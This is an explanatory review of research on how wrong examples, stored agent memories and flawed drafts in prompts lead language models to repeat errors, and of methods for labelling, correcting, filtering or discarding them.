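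It is harder to say how often this happens in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures of AI agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in simulated household tasks. These figures are rough guesses, as the researchers more or less concede, because an agent may repeat itself for other reasons.

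### Mistakes stored in memory

Some agents keep a record of past tasks and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. A failed attempt at one problem can then become a demonstration for another. For example, an agent that once priced 12 pens at 12 × $2 = $24 could retrieve that solution when it has to price 20 notebooks.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's route over the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples. Depending on the setup, the agents then stored nothing new, every attempt, or only attempts that agreed with the known right answer.

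| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only right attempts | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

EHRAgent did three times as well when its memory held only correct attempts as when it held all attempts, even though the memory was less than half the size. Two of the agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored none. The third was hardly affected, with a difference of three answers in 1,200.

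The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency experience-following and also observed it in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It is useful when the stored solution is right, but when the solution is wrong, the agent may repeat the error, store the result and pass the error on to a third task.

The clearest evidence for this comes from AgentDriver. For each task, the researchers retrieved the same examples as before but replaced the agent's own routes with the correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions widened over successive tasks, as one would expect if errors were spreading from task to task. A constant gap would have shown only that bad examples are worse than good ones.

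These results are compatible with Verma's finding that solutions to other tasks made no difference, because those solutions were all correct and rarely close to what the new task required. Fewer than 2% of the retrieved programs were very similar to a right solution. An agent with thousands of stored attempts at similar tasks will often find a close match, which it can use almost unchanged, like a draft. This difference supports the view that a demonstration's errors matter most when the model can apply the demonstration with little change.

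Many newer agents store general rules inferred from past attempts, either with the attempts or in place of them. A false rule can return after it is deleted. Suppose a shopping agent concludes that the cheapest item is always the right one and buys accordingly for a week. If somebody then deletes the rule but leaves the records of that week's purchases, the agent may infer the same rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction.

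They tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on simulated household tasks, shopping and science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks when they stored only their past attempts, 49.0% when they stored only rules, and 49.3% when they stored both. In another comparison, agents wrote guidance for each task and either kept it for later tasks or discarded it. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 26.7% of the household tasks when it kept the guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger model on these tasks, succeeded on 92.7% when it kept the guidance and 96.0% when it discarded it.

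Stored rules therefore harmed the weaker model more, as wrong drafts did in the other studies. But a stored rule can lower performance without being false, for example if it suited the old task but not the new one. Wang and colleagues found that doubtful rules tended to appear after earlier doubtful rules. They describe this as an association consistent with error reproduction, not as proof that one rule caused the next.

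## Marking, explaining and correcting the error

In most corruption studies, nothing in the prompt indicates that a solution is wrong. A prompt writer who knows about a mistake can correct it or add an error signal, which is any indication that a piece of reasoning is wrong. Here are six ways to treat the wrong method in the pens demonstration, where 3 pens cost $2 and the task is to find the price of 12.

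| Treatment | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Incorrect solution: 12 × 2 = 24. |
| Correct solution beside the wrong one | Incorrect solution: 12 × 2 = 24. Correct solution: 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8. |
| Corrective explanation | Incorrect solution: 12 × 2 = 24. The $2 pays for 3 pens, not one, so first find the number of packs. Correct solution: 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8. |
| General warning | Some of these solutions may contain mistakes. Solution: 12 × 2 = 24. |
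| Stated source | A student's solution: 12 × 2 = 24. |
| Targeted correction | Packs needed for 12 pens, at 3 pens per pack: 4. |

The bare label rules out the answer 24 but doesn't indicate the right method. A corrective explanation shows where the solution goes wrong and how to fix it. With a general warning, the model has to determine which solutions are unreliable, and it may treat correct ones as unreliable too. The targeted correction omits the mistake and gives the right result for the failed step.

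### Shuffled numbers

The best-known early test of pairing wrong solutions with correct ones used mistakes nobody would make. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four demonstrations, each with a right and a wrong explanation. Accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems rose to 79.0%, from 69.2% with ordinary demonstrations. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions, it rose to 56.8% from 40.8%.

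Software made each wrong explanation by shuffling the numbers, equations and names in a correct one. In one demonstration, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, which comes to 3 × 2 = 6 pages each time, 6 × 2 = 12 a week and 12 × 52 = 624 a year. The shuffled version leaves each equation true but puts it in the wrong place, so James writes each friend 12 × 52 = 624 pages a week and ends up with 12 pages a year.

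A pilot experiment by Chia and colleagues suggests that more plausible mistakes help less. It compared five kinds of wrong rationale, including the invalid calculation about Leah's chocolates from the 2022 study by Wang, Min and colleagues. Averaged over GSM8K and Bamboogle, accuracy was 55.0% with ordinary demonstrations, 60.8% with invalid reasoning of that kind, and between 64.3% and 66.6% with the other four kinds, whose numbers or wording were irrelevant or in the wrong order. Nonsense may help more because it is easier for a model to identify as something to avoid, but the pilot did not test this.

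The size of the gains is also doubtful. On three of the seven tests in the main experiment, demonstrations with ordinary rationales did worse than demonstrations with only answers, which is unusual for word problems and suggests a weak baseline. The prompts with wrong explanations were longer, and the experiment did not control for length.

### The case for explanations

Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, wrote more natural mistakes by hand and explained each one. In one demonstration, Jane has visited a bookshop on the 16th of every month since October 2009, and today is her fifth visit. The demonstration gives a wrong solution that puts today in March 2010, then an explanation that the fifth visit falls in February, and then the correct solution.

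The researchers tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Pro and DeepSeek 67B on GSM8K and four reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Compared with correct demonstrations alone, the explained mistakes raised accuracy in 17 of 20 comparisons and lowered it slightly in one. The average gain was 2.3 points. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 81.0% on GSM8K, which is higher than its score with contrasting demonstrations in Chia and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model, but the higher score is another reason to doubt the earlier baseline.

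Cui and colleagues then removed the explanations and tested GPT-3.5-Turbo again.

| Test | Correct demonstrations only | With unexplained mistakes | With explained mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns | 68.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 56.5% | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Dates | 82.3% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 81.3% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.4% |

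Demonstrations with unexplained mistakes still beat ordinary ones on three of the five tests, so the scores don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the explanations are necessary. Explaining the mistakes added about 2 points on average but only half a point on GSM8K, or roughly 7 of its 1,319 problems.

Models seemed to learn more from model-made errors than from handmade ones. This was tested only on the penguin questions, where DeepSeek 67B scored 88.4% with model-made errors and 82.9% with handmade ones. Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained less, and GPT-4o-mini scored 99.3% either way. These percentages fit a test of 146 questions, so the three gains amount to eight, four and two more right answers. People still wrote the explanations for the model-made errors.

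Changing the example questions affected scores more than most of the wrong solutions did. The experiment with model-made errors used different questions in its demonstrations, and this change alone raised scores with ordinary demonstrations from 91.1% to 99.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 74.0% to 81.5% for DeepSeek 67B.

### The case against explanations

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a larger study. They compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight demonstrations:

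ordinary = (question, right solution)

unexplained = (question, wrong solution, right solution)

explained = (question, wrong solution, explanation, right solution)

The wrong solutions were real mistakes by older or smaller Llama models, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. In one example, a box holds 4 bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong solution correctly finds 400 calories in a bag, then divides by 4 instead of multiplying. The explained version adds a few sentences about that division, while the unexplained version goes straight to the correct total of 1,600.

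Seven models solved new problems, corrected wrong solutions and judged whether solutions or single steps were right. The problems came from four datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Across all tasks, the models did better with unexplained mistakes than with explained ones in 88% of comparisons, and better than with ordinary demonstrations in 85%.

Those percentages count wins of any size, including wins on tasks other than solving problems. When the models solved new problems, demonstrations with unexplained mistakes raised accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points over ordinary demonstrations and 1.9 points over demonstrations with explained mistakes. The table shows each model's accuracy at solving problems, averaged over the four datasets.

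| Model | Ordinary | Explained mistakes | Unexplained mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Command R | 44.0% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| Command R+ | 51.8% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Command R, updated | 57.3% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| Command R+, updated | 60.4% | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 26.1% | 27.7% | 28.6% |
| WizardLM | 75.4% | 75.4% | 76.3% |

Every model did better with unexplained mistakes than with explained ones, but the advantage of unexplained mistakes over ordinary demonstrations is less certain. The two versions of Command R+ each gained more than 10 points on GSM8K, and these two results make up almost half of the total gain across all 28 comparisons. The original Command R did worse with unexplained mistakes than with ordinary demonstrations, losing 7.5 points on ASDiv, another set of word problems.

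Adding a wrong solution makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might help. Alazraki and colleagues therefore gave the models 14 ordinary demonstrations, which took up about as much space as eight with unexplained mistakes and covered more problems. The models still did better with the prompts that included mistakes in over 80% of comparisons across the tasks.

This control does not show that the second solution has to be wrong. A prompt with two different correct solutions to each question would test that. The control also does not cover the comparison between explained and unexplained mistakes, because the explained prompts were the longest.

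The researchers also checked whether models could explain errors without seeing sample explanations. Four human experts rated 300 explanations that models had written while judging GSM8K solutions, with 100 from each kind of prompt. On a scale from 0 (poor) to 2 (good), the explanations averaged 1.01 when the prompt contained explained mistakes, 0.98 when it contained unexplained mistakes and 0.68 when it contained ordinary demonstrations.

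One solution the models had to judge introduced x for an unknown number of fish but never calculated its value. After ordinary demonstrations, a model called the solution correct and reported its answer as 14 fish, which appeared nowhere in the solution. After either kind of prompt with mistakes, the model pointed out the missing calculation. The ratings suggest that models can infer what an explanation would have contained. However, a score near 1 is only fair, and a model that critiques someone else's solution well may still solve a new problem badly.

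### Possible reasons for the conflict

The quality of the explanations may account for part of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for a few chosen mistakes. Alazraki and colleagues used GPT-4 to diagnose the errors of weaker models. Some of those models' answers were probably muddled throughout, and an explanation that identifies the wrong error could mislead the prompted model. Testing Alazraki and colleagues' prompts with handwritten explanations could settle this.

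The tasks also differ. Cui and colleagues found the largest benefits, 3 to 4 points, when the model had to track swapped objects or calculate dates. On GSM8K, the one dataset that both studies used, explanations added half a point for GPT-3.5-Turbo and lowered the scores of Alazraki and colleagues' models by 2.5 points on average. In arithmetic, a model can compare 400 / 4 with 80 × 20 and detect the difference. It may be harder to identify why one account of who is holding which ball is wrong.

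Explaining the error in a demonstration also adds text that isn't part of a solution. A model might imitate the critique and start looking for faults instead of solving the problem. Alazraki and colleagues anticipated this and allowed very long outputs. This leaves room for the answer after a critique, but the critique can still distract the model.

For mathematics, the larger study deserves more weight, since Cui and colleagues tested removing explanations on only one model. The larger study's results make models look different from students, who learned more from errors when they gave or received an explanation. But both studies of explanations used models from 2024 or earlier without reasoning training. Neither measured how often models copied the mistakes in the examples, so they cannot show whether an explanation makes a model less likely to repeat those mistakes.

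### Telling a model that a draft is wrong

In the experiments on demonstrations, the wrong solution belonged to a different problem and came with a correct one. Cheng and colleagues tested a harder case in *Contextual Drag*, where the prompt contained a wrong draft solution to the problem the model had to solve, and no correct one. They usually asked the model to check whether the draft was right. In a second version of the prompt, they stated six times in capital letters that the draft was incorrect and told the model not to copy its final answer.

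They tested this version on six open reasoning models from 2025 and eight tasks. In 42 of the 48 model-task combinations, accuracy stayed below clean-slate accuracy. In the Game of 24, the models' solutions also remained closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without that draft.

However, the label helped most of the models, which is easy to miss when comparing only with clean-slate accuracy. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the eight tasks, in percentage points, compared with having no draft.

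| Model | Wrong draft, model must judge it | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −16.5 | −18.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −31.8 | −20.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | −19.5 | −3.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | −17.4 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −21.6 | −6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −22.9 | −10.0 |

Labelling the draft as wrong removed more than three-quarters of the loss for the two Nvidia Nemotron models. It made no difference to GPT-OSS-120B on average, but it made that model much worse at mathematics. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3% without a draft, 43.8% when it had to judge the wrong draft and 25.0% when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues do not explain this drop.

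Some of the recovery comes from multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with the labelled draft than with no draft, and Nemotron-32B rose from 67.3% to 80.3%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the label rules out one of the few possible answers. On a question with four options, ruling out a wrong one raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3.

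Eliminating an option can't fully explain the results, because all six models lost accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which is also multiple choice. It also doesn't explain most of the improvement on other tests, since Nemotron-32B's average loss without the two multiple-choice tests still shrank from 17.3 to 5.9 points when the draft had a label. A fairer baseline would give the model the same information without the reasoning, for instance by telling it that the answer to the notebooks question is not 80. With that baseline, the harm from a labelled draft would probably look larger on multiple-choice tests.

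The labelled prompt also kept the instruction to check the draft, which causes much of the drop in GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics scores. On AIME 2024, adding the label left the model's score at 17.5%, whereas removing the instruction had raised it to 41.3%. Cheng and colleagues did not test a label without the instruction, although that is the prompt a user would most naturally write.

### When the model finds the error

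A label written by someone else might influence a model less than its own judgement does. Cheng and colleagues went back to the answers from their usual prompt and kept only those in which the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. They compared the accuracy of these answers with clean-slate accuracy on the same problems.

In contest mathematics, both Nemotron models now did better than with no draft. Nemotron-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 83.8% to 93.3%. It gained an average of about 5 points over the four competitions but lost about 3 on the other four tasks. Nemotron-7B gained about 9 points in mathematics and 3 on the other tasks.

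GPT-OSS-20B remained about 20 points below its clean-slate accuracy in mathematics. On AIME 2024, 23.4 points of its 34.4-point loss persisted even when the model had recognised that the draft was wrong, so failure to spot the error explains only part of the loss. The Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B gained on some tasks and lost on others.

This comparison favours the model, because it keeps only the more successful attempts. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, found a similar link in 12 models that answer questions about images. The models were better at answering the original question when they had correctly classified an error planted in written reasoning. Keeping only correct diagnoses therefore tends to keep questions that a model can already answer, which makes the Nemotron models' gains uncertain. GPT-OSS-20B's losses are more convincing, because they appeared despite the favourable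 selection.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the model understood the mistake either. Every draft was wrong, so a model could pass the filter by always answering "incorrect" or by finding fault with a correct step. In Shi and colleagues' test, even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the type of error in only 66.7% of cases when the prompt stated that there was one. Human experts scored 76% to 90%. A model can reject 20 × 4 = 80 for the wrong reason, such as a supposed multiplication slip, and then repeat the actual error of multiplying the number of notebooks by the pack price.

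### Why marked mistakes help in some prompts and harm in others

The studies of demonstrations found small gains from marked mistakes, while *Contextual Drag* mostly found losses. They differ in three ways at once.

| Study | The wrong solution is for | Correct solution to that problem included | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chia and colleagues | Another problem | Yes | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Cui and colleagues | Another problem | Yes | Four without reasoning training |
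| Alazraki and colleagues | Another problem | Yes | Seven without reasoning training |
| Cheng and colleagues | The test problem | No | Six reasoning models |

Reasoning training is unlikely to be the main cause. Verma's small programming models did not have it, and they too did worse after seeing their own failed programs, even when told that the program was wrong. Nemotron-32B and GPT-OSS-20B differ in how well they use an error signal, and the same mistakes in demonstrations helped Command R+ but hurt Command R. But these are differences between individual models, not between models with and without reasoning training.

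The missing correct solution might matter more. In the pens example, the correct solution gives the model a method to follow, whereas marking a solution "incorrect" without correcting it leaves the model with only the wrong method. The mixed drafts in *Contextual Drag* can't show whether this is true, because a correct draft gives the model the answer as well as the method.

Alazraki and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a task in which models had to correct a wrong solution to the test problem after seeing demonstrations about other problems. Demonstrations with unexplained mistakes raised accuracy by 4.4 points over ordinary ones, the largest gain on any of their tasks. Seeing other wrong solutions corrected seems to help a model correct the one it is given. The task used only problems that a weaker model had got wrong, so we can't tell from the scores whether the wrong solution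 itself did harm.

The most likely cause is that the draft is for the test problem itself, so a model can reuse the draft's numbers and steps even while rejecting its answer. This conclusion is provisional because the studies of marked mistakes don't separate that cause from another possible one, the lack of a correct solution.

An experiment could separate the two by giving the same models a labelled wrong solution to either the notebooks question or the pens question. Half of the prompts would also include a correct solution to the notebooks question with different numbers, such as 35 notebooks (35 / 5 = 7, then 7 × 4 = 28), to show the right method without revealing the answer of 16. If the wrong solution did harm only when this correct one was absent, the missing method would be the cause.

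### Warnings and sources

A general warning is weaker than a label because it doesn't identify which solution is wrong. In their usual prompt, Cheng and colleagues ask the model to look for fatal mistakes in a draft that may be right or wrong, which works much like a warning. Giving the draft a definite label instead raised accuracy in 39 of 48 combinations of model and task.

Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison. In one version of their test, the prompt stated that the reasoning contained an error, and the model had to identify its type. In the other, the model first had to decide whether there was an error. Without the statement, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 66.7% to 61.4%, and the score of Kimi K2.5, the best open model, fell from 60.2% to 51.6%. All 1,997 pieces of reasoning contained an error, so the test could not measure how often a model would find fault with correct reasoning.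 Such false alarms are the main risk of warning a model about errors when most examples in the prompt are sound.

Stating who wrote an example should also matter if models infer the task from the evidence in the prompt. In the earlier off-by-one calculation, which used invented numbers, each wrong sum favoured the odd rule, "add, then add one", by a factor of 45, because an ordinary writer would make that mistake in only 2% of cases. If the prompt credits the sums to a young pupil who makes it in 30% of cases, the factor drops to 3.

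| Stated writer | Chance of the mistake | Factor per example | Odds after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young pupil | 30% | 3 | 370 to 1 for ordinary addition |
| Ordinary writer | 2% | 45 | 9 to 1 for the odd rule |
| Expert | 0.1% | 900 | 72,900 to 1 for the odd rule |

On this account, a model should copy an expert's mistakes more readily than a pupil's, and a label of "incorrect" should remove the evidence for the odd rule. *Contextual Drag* gives reason to doubt that models behave this way, because the structure of its labelled drafts still influenced the new solutions. Induction heads could produce this influence.

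Aravindan and Kejriwal credited their false claims to the problem's author, but this does not isolate the effect of the source. A direct test would be to credit the same plausible wrong solution, such as 12 × 2 = 24, to a student, an expert or nobody, and compare how often the model copies it.

### Targeted corrections

A prompt can also correct a model's mistakes without showing them. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) did this for planning problems, such as finding a route through a maze. Models often broke the rules of these problems, for instance by walking through walls, even when the prompt contained a map.

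In their method, the model writes its plan as a series of small, named steps, one of which lists the legal moves from a given square. A simulator follows the plan and finds the first illegal move. It then works out the correct list for that square, for example only north and south from (3, 4), and the method adds this line to the prompt. In most of the tasks, the method can also correct the first legal move that leads away from the shortest route. The added line leaves out the model's wrong move. After a set of training problems, the prompt stays fixed, and the model solves new problems without the simulator.

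The table shows Kumar and Cohen's results for DeepSeek V3 on 100 new problems per task, before and after corrections from 60 training problems.

| Task | Legal plans, before | Legal plans, after | Reached the goal, before | Reached the goal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 8 × 8 grid | 40% | 89% | 33% | 89% |
| Maze, 10 × 10 grid | 20% | 40% | 16% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 21% | 63% | 17% | 49% |
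| Sokoban with one box | 19% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| Stacking five blocks | 50% | 68% | 48% | 66% |

The corrections were better at preventing illegal moves than at getting the model to the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, a legal push can leave a box stuck in a corner. A correction about one move gives little warning of what will happen several moves later.

Short corrections worked much better than complete worked examples. On the two-room grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections gave the 89% success rate, while 20,000 characters of solved routes gave 9%. A complete route contains many steps the model could already do and doesn't show which other moves would have been illegal.

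Targeting the model's own mistakes mattered mainly when the prompt lacked other information. In a maze test with Claude Haiku 4.5, when the prompt included the map, 59% of plans were legal after corrections of the model's first error and 52% after correct lines about random squares. With only 100 problems, this difference could be due to chance. Without the map, the figures were 32% and 8%.

Some of the benefit may come from telling the model where the walls are. But the corrections also taught something more general, since corrections from 120 mazes of size 10 × 10 raised DeepSeek V3's success rate in 15 × 15 mazes from 9% to 49%. The corrections also helped without the special format. When Kumar and Cohen added them to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt as plain sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5's share of legal plans rose from 26% to 63% with the map and from 4% to 55% without it.

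Corrections can themselves be wrong, and then they become flawed examples. Kumar and Cohen altered some corrections at random by adding, removing or replacing a move. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced legal plans 57% of the time with sound corrections, 51% when a tenth of them were faulty, 47% when a fifth were and 36% when half were. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections with the map in view, 35% of the plans were legal, about the same as when half the corrections were faulty. The simulator still located the errors in that test, so the loss came from the content of the corrections.

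## Ways to stop errors from spreading

A prompt writer can label or correct an error only if they know where it is. Often nobody knows, because the examples come from a large collection or from the model's own earlier work. Researchers have tried to limit the damage by repairing or removing demonstrations before the model answers, cleaning or discarding drafts, and training models to recover from errors. Researchers can also switch off the attention heads that copy errors, but this requires access to the model's internals, and the benefit varies widely.

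### Repairing demonstrations

After testing flawed demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced CD-CoT, a method for repairing them. It needs one demonstration that is known to be correct. The model is given this demonstration alongside each flawed one and rewrites the flawed explanation five times, using the correct one as a guide. A script discards every rewrite whose answer differs from the original answer and picks two of the rest at random, which gives two repaired versions of the prompt. The model then solves the test question five times, twice with one version and three times with the other, and the most common answer becomes the final answer.

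With GPT-3.5, CD-CoT raised accuracy on the NoRa benchmark by an average of 17.8 points compared with the flawed demonstrations. The rewriting, the vote and the extra clean demonstration in the final prompt might each contribute to that gain. The table separates their effects for prompts with a medium number of false steps, which in base 9 means four per rationale.

| Task | Flawed demonstrations | Clean one added | Voting only | Rewriting and voting | Full CD-CoT |
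|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 10.1% | 31.7% | 15.3% | 49.7% | 58.7% |
| Commands, same length as the examples | 26.1% | 33.0% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 41.3% |
| Family relations | 33.4% | 40.8% | 44.7% | 53.0% | 49.7% |

On the base-9 task, most of the improvement came from rewriting. On the command task, rewriting added only about a point beyond voting, and the clean demonstration in the final prompt mattered more. Part of the gain does not come from repairing errors, since CD-CoT also raised base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 60.7% when all the demonstrations were already clean.

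Voting alone did little in base 9 because it only removes errors that differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model copies the same error in 60% of its attempts and is right in the other 40%. The copied answer wins a vote over five attempts 68% of the time, so voting makes the error more common. If the model copies the error in only 30% of attempts, the copied answer wins 16% of the time.

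CD-CoT takes 15 rewrites and five solutions for a prompt with three flawed demonstrations, though a prompt writer who reuses the demonstrations would need to make the rewrites only once. It also needs a model that can do the rewriting. With CD-CoT, Gemini Pro's score in base 9 with a medium level of false steps rose from 21.2% to 76.7%, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 stayed at 2.7%. Mixtral reached only 4.7% with CD-CoT, compared with 12.5% when the clean demonstration was added without any rewriting.

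The selection step would also fail on a demonstration with a wrong answer. The answers in NoRa are all correct, so a rewrite that keeps the answer is probably sound. But the pens demonstration with the wrong method ends in 24, and a good rewrite would change the answer to 8. The script would discard that rewrite and keep the ones that still end in 24.

### Self-correction without a clean example

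Zhou and colleagues also tried several methods that don't use a clean demonstration, and most did badly. When GPT-3.5 reviewed and corrected its own answers, its base-9 accuracy with clean demonstrations fell from 46.4% to 24.3%. With irrelevant steps in the demonstrations, it fell from 32.1% to 15.0%. With false steps, where accuracy was already low, it rose slightly, from 13.1% to 14.8%.

The likely reason is that the model had no standard for judging the steps. GPT-3.5 could barely add in base 9 by itself, so it could hardly tell a stray step from a necessary one. One method hides parts of the text and has the model fill them in. In one case, it left the stray sum 9 + 8 = 17 in place and changed the remainder of 14 divided by 9 from the correct 5 to 8.

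The results on family relations support this explanation. GPT-3.5 already had some knowledge of that subject, and when the demonstrations contained false steps, the same fill-in method raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 56.3%, higher than CD-CoT's 50.1%. On the command task, which the model could barely do without demonstrations, the method lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 10.5%.

Telling the model where the first false step was also did not work as well as giving it a clean example. Base-9 accuracy rose only from 13.1% to 20.9%, and accuracy on family relations fell from 32.8% to 12.8%.

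Giving a model the correct answer may not help it find wrong steps in a solution. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four newer models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, look for redundant, invalid or missing steps in written solutions. Supplying the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the difference in the twelfth was tiny.

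CRAFT, a method from Ling and colleagues, relies on agreement between solutions. The model solves a problem five times. Software removes steps whose wording is unusual for the group, links the remaining steps in a graph and drops the links that too few solutions share. The model then writes a new solution by following the graph. Ling and colleagues report better accuracy on both logic and mathematics. However, CRAFT cleans the model's own solutions but doesn't correct the prompt. If a flawed demonstration led all five solutions to multiply the number of pens by the pack price, CRAFT would keep that step because the solutions agree on it.

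### Removing the demonstration before the answer

Correct demonstrations can also harm reasoning models, and repairing demonstrations does not help with this. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang and colleagues address the problem with Insight-to-Solve, which lets the model learn from a demonstration and then solve the problem without that demonstration in the prompt.

The model first compares the two questions without seeing the demonstration's solution. For the pens and notebooks, it might note that both ask for the price of many items sold in packs, but the pack sizes differ. It then reads the demonstration's reasoning alongside this comparison and writes down what carries over, such as finding the number of packs and multiplying by the price of a pack. Finally, it solves the notebooks question with only these notes to help. A longer version adds rounds in which the model suggests changes to its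 reasoning, checks them and applies the best one.

The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025. It also includes voting over independent attempts made without a demonstration, which is another way to use the extra computation.

| Model | No demonstration | Insight-to-Solve | Vote over 3 | With refinement | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
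| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

Insight-to-Solve improved every model by 4 to 6 points, so the demonstrations did no net harm when the model used them this way. But the models could get most of that gain without any demonstration, by voting over several attempts. Wang and colleagues compare the basic method with a vote over three attempts because the model reads the test question three times in each. The basic method beat that vote by 1.3 to 2.7 points, or two to four more right answers out of 150. The version with refinement uses roughly as many calls as a vote over 32 attempts, and it scored slightly lower than that vote with all three models.

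OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gained more, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME 2025, while o1-mini gained 2.7 points. The comparison with voting does not cover these two models.

Refinement was less reliable than the basic method. Most of its benefit on AIME came in the first one or two rounds, and Qwen3-1.7B did best after one. On open-ended general questions graded by another model, refinement lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 51.7% to 49.3%, below the 51.3% it scored without a demonstration.

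All the demonstrations in these tests were high-quality, so the results don't show how well Insight-to-Solve stops planted errors. It should prevent the model from copying a stray number or an arithmetic slip, because those don't belong in a general strategy. But a wrong method, such as "multiply the number of items by the price" from the flawed pens demonstration, is the kind of advice the model would extract. Once the demonstration is gone, the model can no longer check the advice against it.

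### Revising and filtering drafts

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning a draft before the model tries the problem again. With the revise method, the model reads the problem and the draft, then writes an improved solution that replaces the draft in a new prompt. With the filter method, the model first writes a strategy from the problem alone, without working out any steps. It then reads the draft, keeps only the correct steps that fit the strategy, and solves the problem with those steps in the prompt.

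Neither method's final prompt includes the instruction to check the draft, so the fair comparison is with a prompt that contains the uncleaned draft and also omits that instruction. The table shows the average percentage-point change from clean-slate accuracy across the eight tasks after one wrong draft.

| Model | Uncleaned draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −12.5 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
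| GPT-OSS-20B | −18.9 | −6.0 | −5.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | −22.4 | −11.1 | +2.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | −20.9 | −7.5 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −25.1 | −17.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −25.2 | −14.3 | +0.2 |

Filtering worked much better than revising for the Nemotron and Qwen3 models and about equally well for the GPT-OSS models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that errors can still spread during revision because the model has the whole wrong draft in its prompt. Filtering starts from a strategy that the draft could not have influenced.

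The best single result for filtering was on HMMT 2025, where Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with a filtered draft and 80.4% without a draft, a gain of 39 correct answers out of 336. On the same competition, GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with a filtered draft (45.8%) than without a draft (58.6%), but better with a revised one (62.2%).

Adding a second wrong draft also changed the results considerably. Nemotron-32B lost its advantage on HMMT 2025, scoring 79.5%. Qwen3-32B fell from 58.4% with one filtered draft to 31.7% with two on the science questions, but rose from 39.1% to 66.9% on the general-knowledge questions. Nothing about the method explains why the second draft had such large and opposite effects on the two tests.

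When filtering a draft works better than starting without one, it is also unclear how much the filtered draft contributes, because writing a strategy first might help a model even if it never saw a draft. A test with the strategy alone would settle this, but the published comparison does not include one.

### Discarding the draft

Revising takes two calls to the model and filtering takes three, and more drafts require more calls. Deleting the draft takes no extra calls and restores the accuracy the model has without a draft. Filtering did worse than deleting the draft in 29 of the 48 combinations of model and task.

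A user could also use three model calls to make three fresh attempts and take a vote among the answers. Cheng and colleagues did not compare filtering with such a vote, but voting did beat repeated revision in their experiment with GPT-OSS-20B.

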